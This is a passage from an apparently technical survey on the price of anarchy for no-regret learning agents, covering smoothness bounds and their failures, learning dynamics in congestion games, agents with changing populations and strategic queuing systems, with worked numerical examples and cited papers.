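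Public goods fit this pattern because whoever pays for one gets only part of the benefit. Suppose each of 100 agents can spend 1 on testing a shared software library, and each test is worth 0.05 to every principal. If all of them test, each principal gains 5 − 1 = 4. But each agent's own test leaves its principal 0.95 worse off, so no-regret agents almost never test.

An agent that uses a shared resource gets the whole benefit, while the other agents bear most of the harm. Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, study users who divide their jobs among servers of different speeds. A server's average response time is 1 divided by its spare capacity, so it rises without limit as the server fills up. They prove that selfish users put more load on the fast servers than a planner would, and that the price of anarchy has no upper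 limit.

Suppose many small users together send 99 jobs a second to a group of servers. One server can process 100 jobs a second, and 900 others can process one each. If all the jobs go to the fast server, its spare capacity is one job a second and a job takes one second on average. An idle slow server would also take one second, so nobody gains by moving. A planner could send 90 jobs a second to the fast server, where they would take a tenth of a second, and spread the other nine over the slow servers, where they would take about 1.01 seconds. The average response time would fall from 1 second to 0.18, a ratio of about 5.5. If the fast server's capacity were 100 times larger, the load were again one job a second below that capacity, and there were enough slow servers, the ratio would be about 50.

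### Acceptable outcomes that smoothness misses

In a network formation game, agents decide which links to build. Suppose A, B and C need to connect their principals' computer systems. A link costs its builder 3, and anyone can use it. Each agent also incurs a cost of 1 for every link on its shortest path to each of the other two, and its cost is infinite unless it can reach both.

The lowest-cost network has two links and a total cost of 14, of which 6 is for building. Every pure Nash equilibrium is optimal, because some agent would gain by changing any other network. If there were a third link, its builder could drop it, saving 3 and adding only 1 for the longer path. If the network were disconnected, any agent could connect itself at a finite cost.

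Yet no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Suppose that in the optimal plan B and C each build a link to A, but currently A builds both links. Both outcomes produce the same network at the same total cost. But if A alone switches to its part of the plan, it builds nothing, so no links remain and A's cost is infinite. Every optimal plan has the same problem, because two links have at most two builders. At least one agent therefore builds nothing in the plan, and the problem arises when that agent is currently building both links.

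Roughgarden notes that many network formation games have useful bounds for pure equilibria. In the proofs, an agent chooses its deviation after seeing the links the others have built, but the no-regret condition only compares an agent's results with those of fixed actions. He adds that in most of these models the worst case is strictly worse for learners than for pure equilibria, so no extension theorem could give learners the same bounds.

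Learners may still have a guarantee of another kind. In the example with three agents, each agent can always build both of its links at a cost of 6 + 2 = 8. If no agent has regret, their average total cost is therefore at most 3 × 8 = 24, or 1.7 times the optimum.

The problem is milder in games on parallel links with affine costs, where the total cost of a pure equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. But in the game with four players and six resources, choosing at random is also an equilibrium, and its expected total cost is 3/2 of the optimum.

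Any smoothness proof would also cover this equilibrium, so none can give a bound of 4/3. Roughgarden points out that the known proofs of 4/3 rely on facts that hold only for pure equilibria, such as the fact that these equilibria minimise the potential function.

Smoothness can fail even in a small game with bounded payoffs. In a common version of Shapley's game, two players each name a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 if the numbers match. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 if its number is the next one up from player 1's, with 1 following 3. Each player otherwise gets 0, so the highest possible welfare is 1.

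Suppose the planned optimum is for both players to name 1, but player 1 names 1 and player 2 names 3. Both get 0. Player 1 is already playing its part of the optimum, and player 2 would still get 0 if it switched to 1. The smoothness condition then becomes 0 ≥ λ, which is impossible because λ must be positive. Every other optimal pair leads to the same contradiction. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, cite Shapley's game as a simple case in which smoothness guarantees nothing.

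Players without regret together still achieve at least two thirds of the optimum, because either can name a number at random and get 1/3 on average, whatever the other does. The smoothness proof fails because it compares their play with an alternative other than this random choice.

Such gaps seem to be common in games without special structure. Anagnostides and Sandholm found a substantial difference between the smoothness bound and the true price of anarchy in most of the ten randomly generated games they tested. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the smoothness bound must hold for all coarse correlated equilibria, not just Nash equilibria.

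### Costs that do not add up to the social cost

Tolls and fees also make smoothness bounds loose. Suppose a platform charges every agent in an affine congestion game a fee equal to its delay cost. This doubles each agent's cost whatever it does, so its incentives stay the same. The fee only moves money, so the social cost is also unchanged, and the price of anarchy is still at most 5/2.

Ordinary smoothness now has to bound a sum twice as large. The best values for the whole class become λ = 22/5 and μ = 2/5, which give a bound of about 7.3.

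The generalised condition of Chandan and colleagues avoids this by subtracting what the agents currently pay and adding the social cost. With doubled costs, its left-hand side is

2 · Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − 2 · C(s) + C(s) ≤ (10/3) · C(o) − (1/3) · C(s).

Then λ = 10/3 and μ = −1/3, so the bound is again (10/3)/(4/3) = 5/2. Chandan and colleagues prove that generalised smoothness gives the exact worst case for broad classes of games in which agents choose resources and the social cost depends only on how many agents use each one.

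If the agents' costs add up to the social cost, the added and subtracted terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary smoothness condition. Generalised smoothness therefore does not help with the network formation game, the parallel links or Shapley's game.

### Ratios that depend on the zero point

Suppose every car in the two-road example must first drive for an hour on a motorway. Total travel time at equilibrium rises from 100 hours to 200 and the lowest possible total from 75 to 175, so the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14. The agents make the same choices as before and still waste 25 hours. Similarly, if each principal in the dilemma also receives a fixed income of 1, the agents achieve 2.02 out of a possible 4, or about half the optimum instead of 1%.

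The bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games requires that b not be negative in costs of the form ax + b. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* points out that this excludes some realistic costs. If a machine takes 1 second for the first job and 2 for each further one, because it has to cool down in between, the delay with x jobs is 2x − 1 seconds, which is positive whenever anyone uses the machine even though b is −1. The proof of 5/2 does not cover such costs, because one of its inequalities can fail when b is negative.

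Without this restriction, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two agents and two choices each. The paper constructs a game with these costs, here with w = 100:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | w + 1 each (101) | w each (100) |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 each | w + 1 each (101) |

Each of the four outcomes has its own server. Agent 1 uses the two servers in the row it chooses and agent 2 uses the two in the column it chooses, so they always share exactly one. A server costs 0.25 when one agent uses it. When both use it, it costs each of them 0.25 less than the table entry for that outcome. For example, the server for the top right outcome costs each user 99.5x − 99.25, where x is the number of users, which is 0.25 for one user and 99.75 for two.

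The outcome where each agent's cost is 100 and the outcome where it is 1 are both equilibria, because an agent that deviates alone from either raises its cost to 101. The price of anarchy is therefore 100, and it grows without bound as w increases. If these costs are measured delays, the loss is real and the agents badly need to coordinate.

In the paper's other example, two agents each choose one of two servers. An agent's cost is 0.0001 if it has a server to itself and 0.01 if both choose the same one. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, with an expected total cost of 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 when they use different servers. The ratio is about 50, but the loss is less than 0.01. Adding 1 to the cost of every choice would reduce the ratio to about 1.005 without changing the loss.

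A straight line fitted to measured delays can easily have a negative b, and the bound of 5/2 then does not apply, even if the line fits well.

### A ratio without units

A similar problem arises when principals measure their payoffs on different scales. Suppose a dilemma pays each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, and if only one agent defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both defect, so welfare is 4 out of a possible 6, or 67%. If we triple all of agent 1's payoffs, its preferences stay the same and both agents still defect. But welfare is now 8 out of a possible 13, or 62%, and the best outcome is now for agent 1 to defect alone.

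Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, propose a measure that avoids both problems. They multiply, rather than add, the agents' gains over a baseline outcome, such as receiving no resources. Subtracting the baseline removes any constant added to an agent's payoffs, and a change of units cancels in the ratio. With a baseline of 0, the product in the example is 4 out of 9 before the change and 12 out of 27 after it, which is the same fraction.

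They also adapt smoothness to products, and their version still covers learners if we multiply the agents' average gains. Suppose each agent picks one resource and its users share the value equally. An agent that switches alone to the resource it uses in the optimum finds more users there than in the optimum. The ratio between these two numbers of users is at most two on average across agents, and the geometric mean of the ratios cannot exceed their average. The geometric mean of the learners' gains is therefore at least half of the best possible.

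This method requires every agent to do better than the baseline in every outcome other than the baseline itself. In the dilemma with ε = 0.01, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0, so the baseline must be below 0. With a baseline of −0.1 for each agent, the product at equilibrium is 1% of the best one, and with −1 it is about a quarter. The measure therefore removes the arbitrary zero only if people can agree on a baseline. Shilov and colleagues leave most games with costs to future work. If all costs are in hours or dollars and an hour or dollar counts equally for everyone, the ordinary sum is easier to interpret.

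### Checking a particular game

The scale of the costs is the easiest thing to check. If adding a plausible constant to every cost changes the ratio a lot, the loss in hours or money is more informative than the ratio. Cost curves fitted to data also need checking for negative coefficients.

The next step is to take a bad outcome and work out what each agent would get by switching alone to its part of the optimum. If these payoffs add up to a fairly large total, and this holds for other outcomes too, smoothness gives a useful bound. If they add up to almost nothing, we can use each agent's safety level, which is the best average payoff it can secure by itself, possibly by randomising. An agent without regret gets at least this much, so the sum of the safety levels is a lower bound on total welfare. In Shapley's game this sum is two thirds of the optimum. In the dilemma it is only a fraction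 ε of the optimum, and since defecting is always better for each agent, the agents will get no more than that.

For a game small enough to write out in full, a computer can check whether the bound is loose. The conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium are linear, so a linear program can find the lowest average welfare that agents without regret could have. Anagnostides and Sandholm show that another linear program finds the best smoothness bound, whereas computing the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria is NP-hard even with two players, so it probably has no efficient method. If both programs give a low value, learners can do that badly. If only the smoothness bound is low, the low value comes from a limit of the proof technique. Both programs grow with the number of joint outcomes, which is a manageable million or so for twenty agents with two actions each but about a trillion for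 forty.

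## How actual learning compares with the worst case

The guarantees for learners cover every sequence of play with low regret, including some that no ordinary learning algorithm would produce, so agents that run a particular algorithm may do much better than the bound. They may also do worse if the algorithm does not keep their regret as low as the theorem assumes.

### What low regret allows

Average play under no-regret learning approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) proves the converse, that every coarse correlated equilibrium is the limit of average play under some no-regret algorithms.

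*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* gives a simple way for no-regret learners to reproduce an equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. The agents repeatedly play through a finite list of outcomes, in which each outcome appears in proportion to its equilibrium probability. Each agent stores only its own part of the list and the costs it should observe. If it ever observes a different cost, it switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. While everyone follows the list, average play matches the equilibrium and nobody has regret. If someone departs from it, the standard algorithm keeps regret low from then on.

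The worst welfare that no-regret learners can reach in a game is therefore exactly the welfare of its worst coarse correlated equilibrium. To prove a better bound, we have to assume something about how the agents learn beyond how little regret they have.

Agents with low regret can also reach very good outcomes. Monnot and Piliouras describe a protocol in which agents try every combination of actions, communicate their costs through their moves, and compute an approximate Nash equilibrium, which could be the one with the lowest cost. They then play it and use statistical tests to check that the others do too. The protocol has low regret against any opponent, but its early stages take exponentially long.

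Monnot and Piliouras show that in games where two players have two actions each, the worst no-regret outcome costs at most twice as much as the worst Nash equilibrium. If one player has a third action, the ratio between the two costs has no upper limit. But in randomly generated small games, the two costs were often equal, and large differences were rare.

### Why learners leave the worst equilibria

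In the three-agent game that attains the 5/2 bound, the total cost is 15 if all agents take their second choice and 6 if all take their first. Suppose agents 1 and 2 take their first choice with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Agent 0 then expects a cost of 5 + q₁ from its second choice and 5 − q₁ − 2q₂ from its first. The second choice costs 2(q₁ + q₂) more, so it is strictly worse unless agents 1 and 2 are both certain to take their second choice, in which case agent 0's two choices cost the same.

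Exponential weights gives every action a positive probability, so the agents move towards their first choices and reach the optimum. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that, under a broad class of gradual learning rules, agents never approach the bad equilibrium if they start with a positive probability on both choices. But agents that start near it may take many rounds to move away. Suppose each agent takes its first choice 1% of the time at the start, and in each round multiplies each action's weight by e raised to −0.1 times that action's expected cost. The first choice then takes about 250 rounds to reach a probability of one half, or about 2,500 rounds from a start of 0.1%.

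The instability arises because an equilibrium can reach the smoothness bound only if every inequality in the proof holds with equality, including the one stating that no agent gains by switching to its part of the optimum. Every agent must therefore be indifferent between its equilibrium action and its part of the optimum, so it loses nothing by switching. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that this indifference occurs in every worst-case congestion game with convex costs, with or without tolls.

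They also study what happens when agents do prefer their equilibrium actions. Let each agent in turn switch alone to its part of the optimum, add up the increases in their own costs, and divide by the total cost at equilibrium. Hill and colleagues call the result the stability margin, S. Without tolls, the smoothness proof then gives

(1 + S) · C(s) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s),

so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 + S − μ). For affine costs this is 5/(2 + 3S), which falls from 2.5 to 2.17 if S is 0.1 and to 1.43 if S is 0.5. Hill and colleagues compute bounds with a linear program that also covers tolls and is sometimes tighter.

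The formula also applies to learners that do better than every fixed action. If each agent's cost under any fixed action would have been at least 10% higher than its actual cost, the bound is again 2.17. An operator with a full record of play can check this condition without knowing the optimum.

A small change to the three-agent game makes the bad equilibrium stable. If the second choice is discounted by 0.1, agents prefer it whenever q₁ + q₂ is below 5%. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues that such regions are too small to matter for typical learning. That is reasonable if agents start from random strategies, but AI agents may start from a default their developers chose. If that default is the second choice, all three agents start inside the region and stay there.

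Mixed equilibria are usually unstable too. The same paper cites a 2009 result by Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos on congestion games in which agents follow replicator dynamics, the limit of exponential weights as its step size approaches zero. From almost every starting point, the agents avoid unstable mixed equilibria and typically settle on a pure one. In the game with four players and six resources, we should therefore expect such learners to spread out, at a cost of 1 each, even though they would also have no regret if they kept choosing at random, at a cost of 3/2 each.

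A bad pure equilibrium can still attract some learners. In the paper's game with an unlimited price of anarchy, each of two agents has a cost of 1 in one pure equilibrium and w in the other. If w is 2, replicator dynamics leads to the worse equilibrium from 26% of starting points, so the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. If w is 100, at most 1% of starting points lead there, and the average is below twice the optimum. But agents that start from one of those points incur 100 times the optimal cost, so the average is a poor guide for anyone who deploys the agents only once.

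### Algorithms with better welfare guarantees

The results on unstable equilibria concern particular games, but Anagnostides and Sandholm prove an improvement for many smooth games when every agent uses clairvoyant gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent moves an agent's strategy in the direction that would have increased its utility most in the last round. The clairvoyant version chooses the direction that is best against the strategies the other agents are about to play. Each agent's next strategy then depends on the others', but if the steps are small enough, repeated calculation converges to a set of strategies that are consistent with one another.

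The proof depends on an unusual property of the algorithm. An agent's total regret is at most a constant, minus a multiple of the sum of its squared gaps, where its gap in a round is the amount it could have gained by a best response. There are then two cases:

- If the gaps stay large, the regrets become strongly negative. The error term in the smoothness guarantee then changes sign and raises welfare above the usual bound.
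- If the gaps are small in some round, the agents are close to a Nash equilibrium, and welfare is at least that of the worst approximate equilibrium.

The agents' welfare exceeds the smoothness bound whenever welfare at approximate Nash equilibria does. The agents also keep their regret low, so none gives up its own guarantee to help the group.

But the proven gain can be tiny. In the first case, it is ε²/(16(μ+1)LD²) for a gap of ε, where L measures how strongly the agents' strategies affect one another's payoffs and D is the diameter of the set of strategies. With two agents, two actions each, μ = 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is less than 0.0001. The theorem does not guarantee that welfare reaches the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria. Anagnostides and Sandholm also leave open whether the theorem holds for the better-known optimistic gradient descent.

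In common kinds of large games where smoothness guarantees nearly full welfare, optimistic gradient descent reaches a point where almost every agent is close to a best response, while ordinary gradient descent can fail to settle even when smoothness guarantees full welfare. For games in which each agent has two actions and only one other agent affects its payoff, Czechowski and Piliouras give conditions under which agents using any of a wide class of learning rules earn at least as much in total, on average, as they would at a Nash equilibrium.

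### When agents react too strongly

When traffic is divided between two identical roads, an even split is both an equilibrium and optimal, but agents that use a standard learning rule can fail to reach it. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* studies this case with many small agents that run a form of exponential weights at a fixed learning rate ε. The total traffic is N, and a road's delay is its traffic raised to the power p.

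Let x be the share of traffic on the first road. In each round, the agents multiply the odds of taking that road by

exp(−a · (xᵖ − (1−x)ᵖ)), where a = Nᵖ · ln(1/(1−ε)).

The number a combines the learning rate with the largest possible delay, and measures how strongly the agents react. If the share is slightly off balance, at 1/2 + d, the next share is about 1/2 + (1 − ap/2ᵖ)d. A small a moves traffic gently back towards the even split. But once ap/2ᵖ exceeds 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error. The even split is therefore unstable if

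a > 2ᵖ⁺¹/p.

From almost every starting point, the traffic then settles into alternating between two shares, σ and 1 − σ. As a increases, the swings widen until nearly everyone takes the same road in each round, and the total cost approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum.

| Degree p | Threshold for a | Cost under extreme swings, relative to optimum | Worst equilibrium for small agents |
|---|---|---|---|
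| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 204.8 | 1,024 | 3.5 |

The cost rises quickly once *a* exceeds the threshold. With cubic delays, a value of *a* 13% above the threshold makes the shares alternate between 10% and 90%, which costs more than five times the optimum.

A learning rate that works well can become too high when traffic grows. Suppose the delay on each road, in seconds, equals the number of cars on it, and ε = 0.03. With 100 cars, a is about 3, and the traffic settles at an even split. With 200 cars, a is about 6, and each road alternates between about 13 and 187 cars. The average trip then takes about 175 seconds, compared with 100 at an even split.

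These agents have high regret, so this does not contradict the welfare theorem. Each road's delay averages 100 seconds over time, so an agent that always took the same road would save 75 seconds per trip. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett showed that small agents without regret are close to equilibrium on most days, so they could not keep swinging like this.

The version of exponential weights that guarantees low regret divides every payoff by the largest possible one, which keeps a small, but the agents on the two roads respond to raw delays. Scaling the delays would solve the problem here, but the paper objects that agents may not know the largest possible delay and that scaling can make them learn very slowly. For example, if traffic with cubic delays spreads evenly over ten roads, the typical delay is a thousandth of what it would be if everyone took the same road. The ordinary regret bound then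 takes about 920 million rounds to fall to 10% of the typical delay. The relative bound of Foster and colleagues takes only about a million, which is still a long time for agents that choose once a day.

When the roads differ, traffic can become chaotic. In another of the paper's examples, one road always takes 2/3 of an hour. The other takes 2x/3 hours up to a traffic share x of 0.7, and above that its delay rises much more steeply. Under gradient descent with a step size of 1, the share on the second road can cycle from 10% to 70% to 90% and back to 10%. A classic theorem shows that if a cycle of length three exists, some other starting points lead to paths that never settle into a regular pattern.

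The average trip in this cycle takes 0.84 hours, compared with 0.67 at equilibrium and 0.5 at the optimum. Each road's delay still averages 0.67 hours over the cycle, so an operator that compares the roads' average delays will see no problem. The loss appears only in the delays that agents experience, because most of them use the steep road when it is slowest.

Checking whether outcomes satisfy the smoothness bound may not reveal the problem either. Suppose 100 agents share ten servers, and each server's delay equals its number of users. The lowest possible average delay is 10, so a bound of 5/2 times the optimum allows an average of 25. But any agent could get an average delay of 10.9 by picking a server at random, whatever the others do. Agents with an average delay of 25 would therefore satisfy the bound even though they are learning badly.

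### Waste and chaos despite low regret

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that even in some smooth games, agents with low regret can choose a strictly dominated action in every round. Suppose two agents each need one of two servers, and each pays 1 for every agent on its server, including itself. Each can also buy an add-on that costs 0.4 and does nothing. The agents start on different servers, swap after every round, and always buy the add-on. Each pays 1.4 per round but has low regret, because staying on one server without the add-on would mean sharing it every other round and paying 1.5 on average.

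Each agent's loss is 1.4 per round, including 0.4 wasted on the add-on. If it had always used the same server without the add-on, it would have met the other agent half the time and had an average loss of 1.5. Its external regret is therefore negative despite the waste, because every fixed action gives up the benefit of taking turns. Its swap regret is positive, because the agent could keep taking turns and drop the add-on.

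The learning algorithms that produce this behaviour are contrived, because they follow a list, like the one in the first construction, that someone who knew the game prepared in advance. A mean-based learner would soon stop buying the add-on, because its average payoff is clearly lower with the add-on than without it. If exponential weights multiplies each weight by e^(−0.1 × cost) every round, then after 100 rounds an agent is less than 2% as likely to choose a server with the add-on as the same server without it. The example shows that low external regret alone does not rule out waste, but it gives little reason to expect such waste from standard algorithms.

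Low swap regret rules out regular use of dominated actions, but it does not make play predictable. The paper constructs a game with six agents and two actions each in which replicator dynamics is chaotic while swap regret falls in proportion to 1/n. The construction starts from a known chaotic system with three populations, some of which interact with themselves. Each population becomes a pair of mirror-image agents that play against each other, which turns the system into an ordinary game. If both agents in each pair start with the same strategy, their strategies stay identical and follow the original system's chaotic path.

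Swap regret is easy to control here because there are only two actions. An agent can change its play only by always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the regrets for the two fixed actions, so an agent with low external regret also has low swap regret.

The chaos persists under small changes to the game that preserve the symmetry between the pairs. In simulations, it persisted in over 95% of 288 altered versions. But it occurs only if the two agents in each pair start in exactly the same way. When they started about 0.00001 apart, the difference grew until the symmetry broke. Four agents then settled on fixed actions while the other two kept cycling, and which cycle they reached depended on the initial difference. Two copies of one AI model might well start out identical, but they will soon differ if they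 learn from separate random samples.

### The cost of learning and who pays it

Even agents that eventually reach a good outcome can incur high costs on the way. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, measure this with a "price of learning": the expected total cost at a given time, divided by the optimal cost. (Monnot and Piliouras had used the same name for the ratio between the worst no-regret outcome and the worst Nash equilibrium.)

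Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 commuters travelling to the same destination, half from each of two starting points. The commuters use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the value of each route. They usually take the route with the best estimate but sometimes try one at random, less often as time goes on. This method does not guarantee low regret. The researchers ran each simulation for 10,000 steps and repeated it with 40 random seeds. To study inequality, they kept the average learning rate at 0.2 but let one group learn up to five times as fast as the other.

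The first network is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse. Before the road opens, the total travel time at equilibrium is 300, which is also the optimum. Afterwards the optimum is still 300, but the equilibrium total rises to 400 because everyone uses the new road. When all commuters learned at the same rate, the total ended between 300 and 400, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When the rates differed, the faster group had shorter trips and kept this advantage to the end of the run. The price of learning was similar in both cases, so the slower group's disadvantage could not be seen from the total travel time.

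The second network is a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro at three stages: before the North–South line opened in 2018, after it opened, and with a hypothetical additional line from the west of the city to Amstel station. The equilibrium is optimal at every stage, so the price of anarchy is 1. Each new line lowers the total cost at equilibrium and narrows the difference in average cost between commuters from the west and the east.

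| Stage | Total cost at equilibrium | Difference between west and east |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With the further line to Amstel | 6,648 | 4.52 |

Learning commuters did not always get these benefits. In the first two stages, the price of learning eventually fell to 1, but when the groups' learning rates were very different, it stayed well above 1 for thousands of steps. With the North–South line, commuters from the west ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium if those from the east learned faster. With the further line, the price of learning levelled off above 1 for some combinations of rates. Every equilibrium of this network is optimal, so if the commuters' routes had settled by then, some commuters must still have had a faster route available.

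Michailidis and colleagues treat learning speed as a stand-in for resources such as time and information, and they expect adaptive systems to appear in navigation apps too. Principals whose agents gather less data or update less often would then be in the same position as the slower commuters. The researchers suggest giving slower learners targeted information and opening new routes in phases, so that they have time to adapt before faster learners take most of the benefit.

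## Games that change from one round to the next

The welfare theorem compares every round with one optimal outcome, in which each agent takes one fixed action. This works if the same agents play the same game in every round and nothing they do in one round affects later ones. In practice, agents arrive and leave, unfinished work carries over, budgets run down, and opponents respond to what an agent did earlier.

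### Agents that come and go

In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study games in which each agent leaves after each round with probability p and an arbitrary new agent takes its place. An agent stays for 1/p rounds on average, and nobody announces the changes. With 1,000 agents and p = 1%, about ten agents are replaced each round.

Low external regret is too weak a condition when the game changes between rounds. Suppose changes among the other agents give server A a loss of 0 and server B a loss of 1 for 5,000 rounds, and then the reverse for another 5,000. Using either server throughout would give an average loss of 0.5 per round, so an agent with that average has no external regret, even though switching from A to B after round 5,000 would have given a loss of 0. Exponential weights also averages about 0.5, because it is a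 mean-based learner and keeps choosing A until the two servers' total losses are nearly equal, shortly before round 10,000.

Lykouris and colleagues therefore require low adaptive regret. Over every interval of rounds, an agent must do nearly as well as it would have done by playing the best fixed action for that interval. Algorithms that achieve this rely less on the distant past. The paper's algorithm has expected regret of at most C√(ℓ ln(NT)) over an interval of ℓ rounds, where N is the number of actions, T is the total number of rounds and C is a constant below 2.

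The optimum can also change too much for agents to follow. Suppose 100 servers can each take one agent. Agents 1 to 99 can each use the server with their own number or the next one up, and agent 100 can use only server 100. If a newcomer that can use only server 1 replaces agent 100, the other 99 agents must all move up one server for everyone to be served.

The proof avoids this problem by using a benchmark that is nearly optimal and changes rarely. In the example, leaving the newcomer unserved loses only 1% of the welfare, and nobody has to move. Lykouris and colleagues find such benchmarks with greedy algorithms, in which one replacement has only local effects, and with differentially private algorithms, which limit how much one person's data can affect the result for anyone else.

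Suppose an average agent's part in the benchmark, or the agent itself, changes k times in T rounds. This divides the rounds into k + 1 stretches. The regrets from all the stretches add up to at most C√((k+1)T ln(NT)), which is the total when the stretches are equally long. If the benchmark costs at most α times the optimum, then for n agents with costs between 0 and 1

average cost ≤ λα/(1−μ) · average optimum + n/(1−μ) · C√((k+1) ln(NT)/T).

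With ten actions, a million rounds and C = 2, the last factor is about 0.25 if an agent's part changes every 1,000 rounds and about 0.03 if it changes every 100,000.

In large congestion games with linear costs, the guarantee stays close to 5/2 as long as p, the share of the n agents replaced per round, is below a limit that shrinks only like a power of 1/log n. If agents had to restart their learning after every change, p would have to shrink like 1/n. In simultaneous first-price auctions where each agent wants one item, learners achieve close to a quarter of the optimal welfare, and the permitted turnover does not depend on n.

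The permitted turnover is still tiny. If values in this auction lie between 0.1 and 1 and each agent has 1,000 possible bids, the formula guarantees 19% of the optimal welfare only if agents stay for about three billion rounds on average. Real learners may cope with far more turnover than the proof allows, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for agents that stay for a few thousand rounds.

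Foster and colleagues improve the result by using their relative version of regret, which compares an agent's cost with slightly more than the benchmark's cost. If every agent's cost is at least γ, the permitted turnover rises by a factor of 1/γ, or tenfold when γ is 0.1. Agents can also use a simpler algorithm, exponential weights with a small amount of uniform random choice mixed in every round. This keeps every action's probability high enough to recover quickly when conditions change.

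### Work that comes back

Agents can change the game through their own actions, as well as by being replaced. For example, a job that fails today may need another attempt tomorrow. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) models this with agents that each have a queue of jobs, such as data packets waiting for delivery.

In each step, a new job joins each queue with a fixed probability, called the queue's arrival rate. Every agent with waiting jobs sends the oldest to a server of its choice. A server tries only the oldest job it receives and completes it with a fixed probability, called the server's rate. Jobs that are not completed go back to their queues. Each agent learns only whether its own job succeeded. The system is stable if the expected number of waiting jobs stays below some constant forever.

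When unfinished jobs carry over, a welfare guarantee for each round does not ensure that the backlog stays bounded. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) gives an example with two agents, who each receive an average of 0.51 jobs per round, and two servers, which can complete an average of 1 and 0.49 jobs per round. If both agents always use the fast server, each completes about 0.5 jobs per round. The slow server would give an agent only 0.49, so neither has any regret. Together they complete 1 job per round out of a possible 1.49, or 67%, which would be a respectable welfare ratio in a game without carry-over. But 1.02 jobs arrive per round, so the backlog grows without limit, by about 200 jobs every 10,000 rounds.

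The first paper proves that agents with low regret keep the system stable if it has twice the capacity a central scheduler would need. The regret must be low with high probability over long windows of time, not only on average. The factor of two comes from an argument about agents that still have old jobs at the end of such a window. If a server received old jobs at least half of the time, it completed them at half its rate or better. If it was free of old jobs more than half of the time, an agent with an old job would have had priority there during that time. An agent with low regret must therefore have completed jobs elsewhere at about half that server's rate or better.

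No factor smaller than 2 is enough for all systems. Suppose 100 agents each have an arrival rate of 0.0101, and one server has a rate of 1 while 99 others each have a rate of 0.0099. If every agent uses the fast server, each completes 0.01 jobs per step and has no regret. Total arrivals are 1.01, so the backlog grows, although total capacity is 1.98. With more agents in the same arrangement, the ratio of capacity to arrivals approaches 2.

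Stability in this model depends on servers giving priority to older jobs. If servers choose at random among the jobs they receive, agents with few jobs can crowd the fast servers and leave busy agents with too little service. Gaitonde and Tardos construct such systems with n agents that are unstable even with spare capacity of order n^(1/3).

### Patience and buffers

In the example with two agents, suppose the first agent sends a tenth of its jobs to the slow server. When both queues are long, the servers now complete about 1.05 jobs per step, which is enough to keep up. The first agent also benefits because its rival, facing less competition, clears its old jobs. The first agent then more often has the older job when it uses the fast server. It still has positive regret, because the fast server looks better in each step considered alone.

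Gaitonde and Tardos call agents patient if each chooses fixed probabilities for picking servers so as to minimise the long-run growth of its queue. If patient agents are in a Nash equilibrium, e/(e−1), or about 1.58, times the capacity a central scheduler would need is enough to keep the queues stable. This factor is tight because, when many agents choose at random among equally many identical servers, a share 1/e of the servers receive nothing in a given step. The theorem assumes that the agents have already reached an equilibrium, so it doesn't cover agents that are still learning to be patient.

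In *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025) give each server a buffer that holds one job until the server completes it. With this buffer, an agent with an arrival rate of 1/2 can keep up by alternating between two servers with service rates of 1/3, whereas without buffers no number of such servers would be enough. Abel and colleagues prove that if every arrival rate is below 1/2, three times as much capacity as arrivals keeps the learners' queues stable, even without priority for older jobs. They also show that the factor must be at least two.

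Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, find the exact factor. If no agent's arrival rate exceeds r, learners are stable whenever

total arrivals < (1 − r) · total capacity.

The required capacity is therefore 1/(1 − r) times the arrivals. This factor is 2 for r = 1/2, about 1.11 for r = 0.1 and about 1.01 for r = 0.01. As with congestion, the guarantee is best when each agent is small.

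A single agent can produce the worst case. Suppose it always has a job to send and chooses at random among 1,000 slow servers, which can together complete one job per step. Each server receives jobs about as fast as it can complete them, so it is busy half the time and rejects half the jobs it receives. The servers therefore complete one job every two steps, half their capacity. The agent has no regret because no server is free more often than another. In simulations by Palma Foster and Tardos, the standard algorithm Exp3 settled into almost exactly the worst-case pattern when the agent always had jobs waiting, so spare capacity is necessary.

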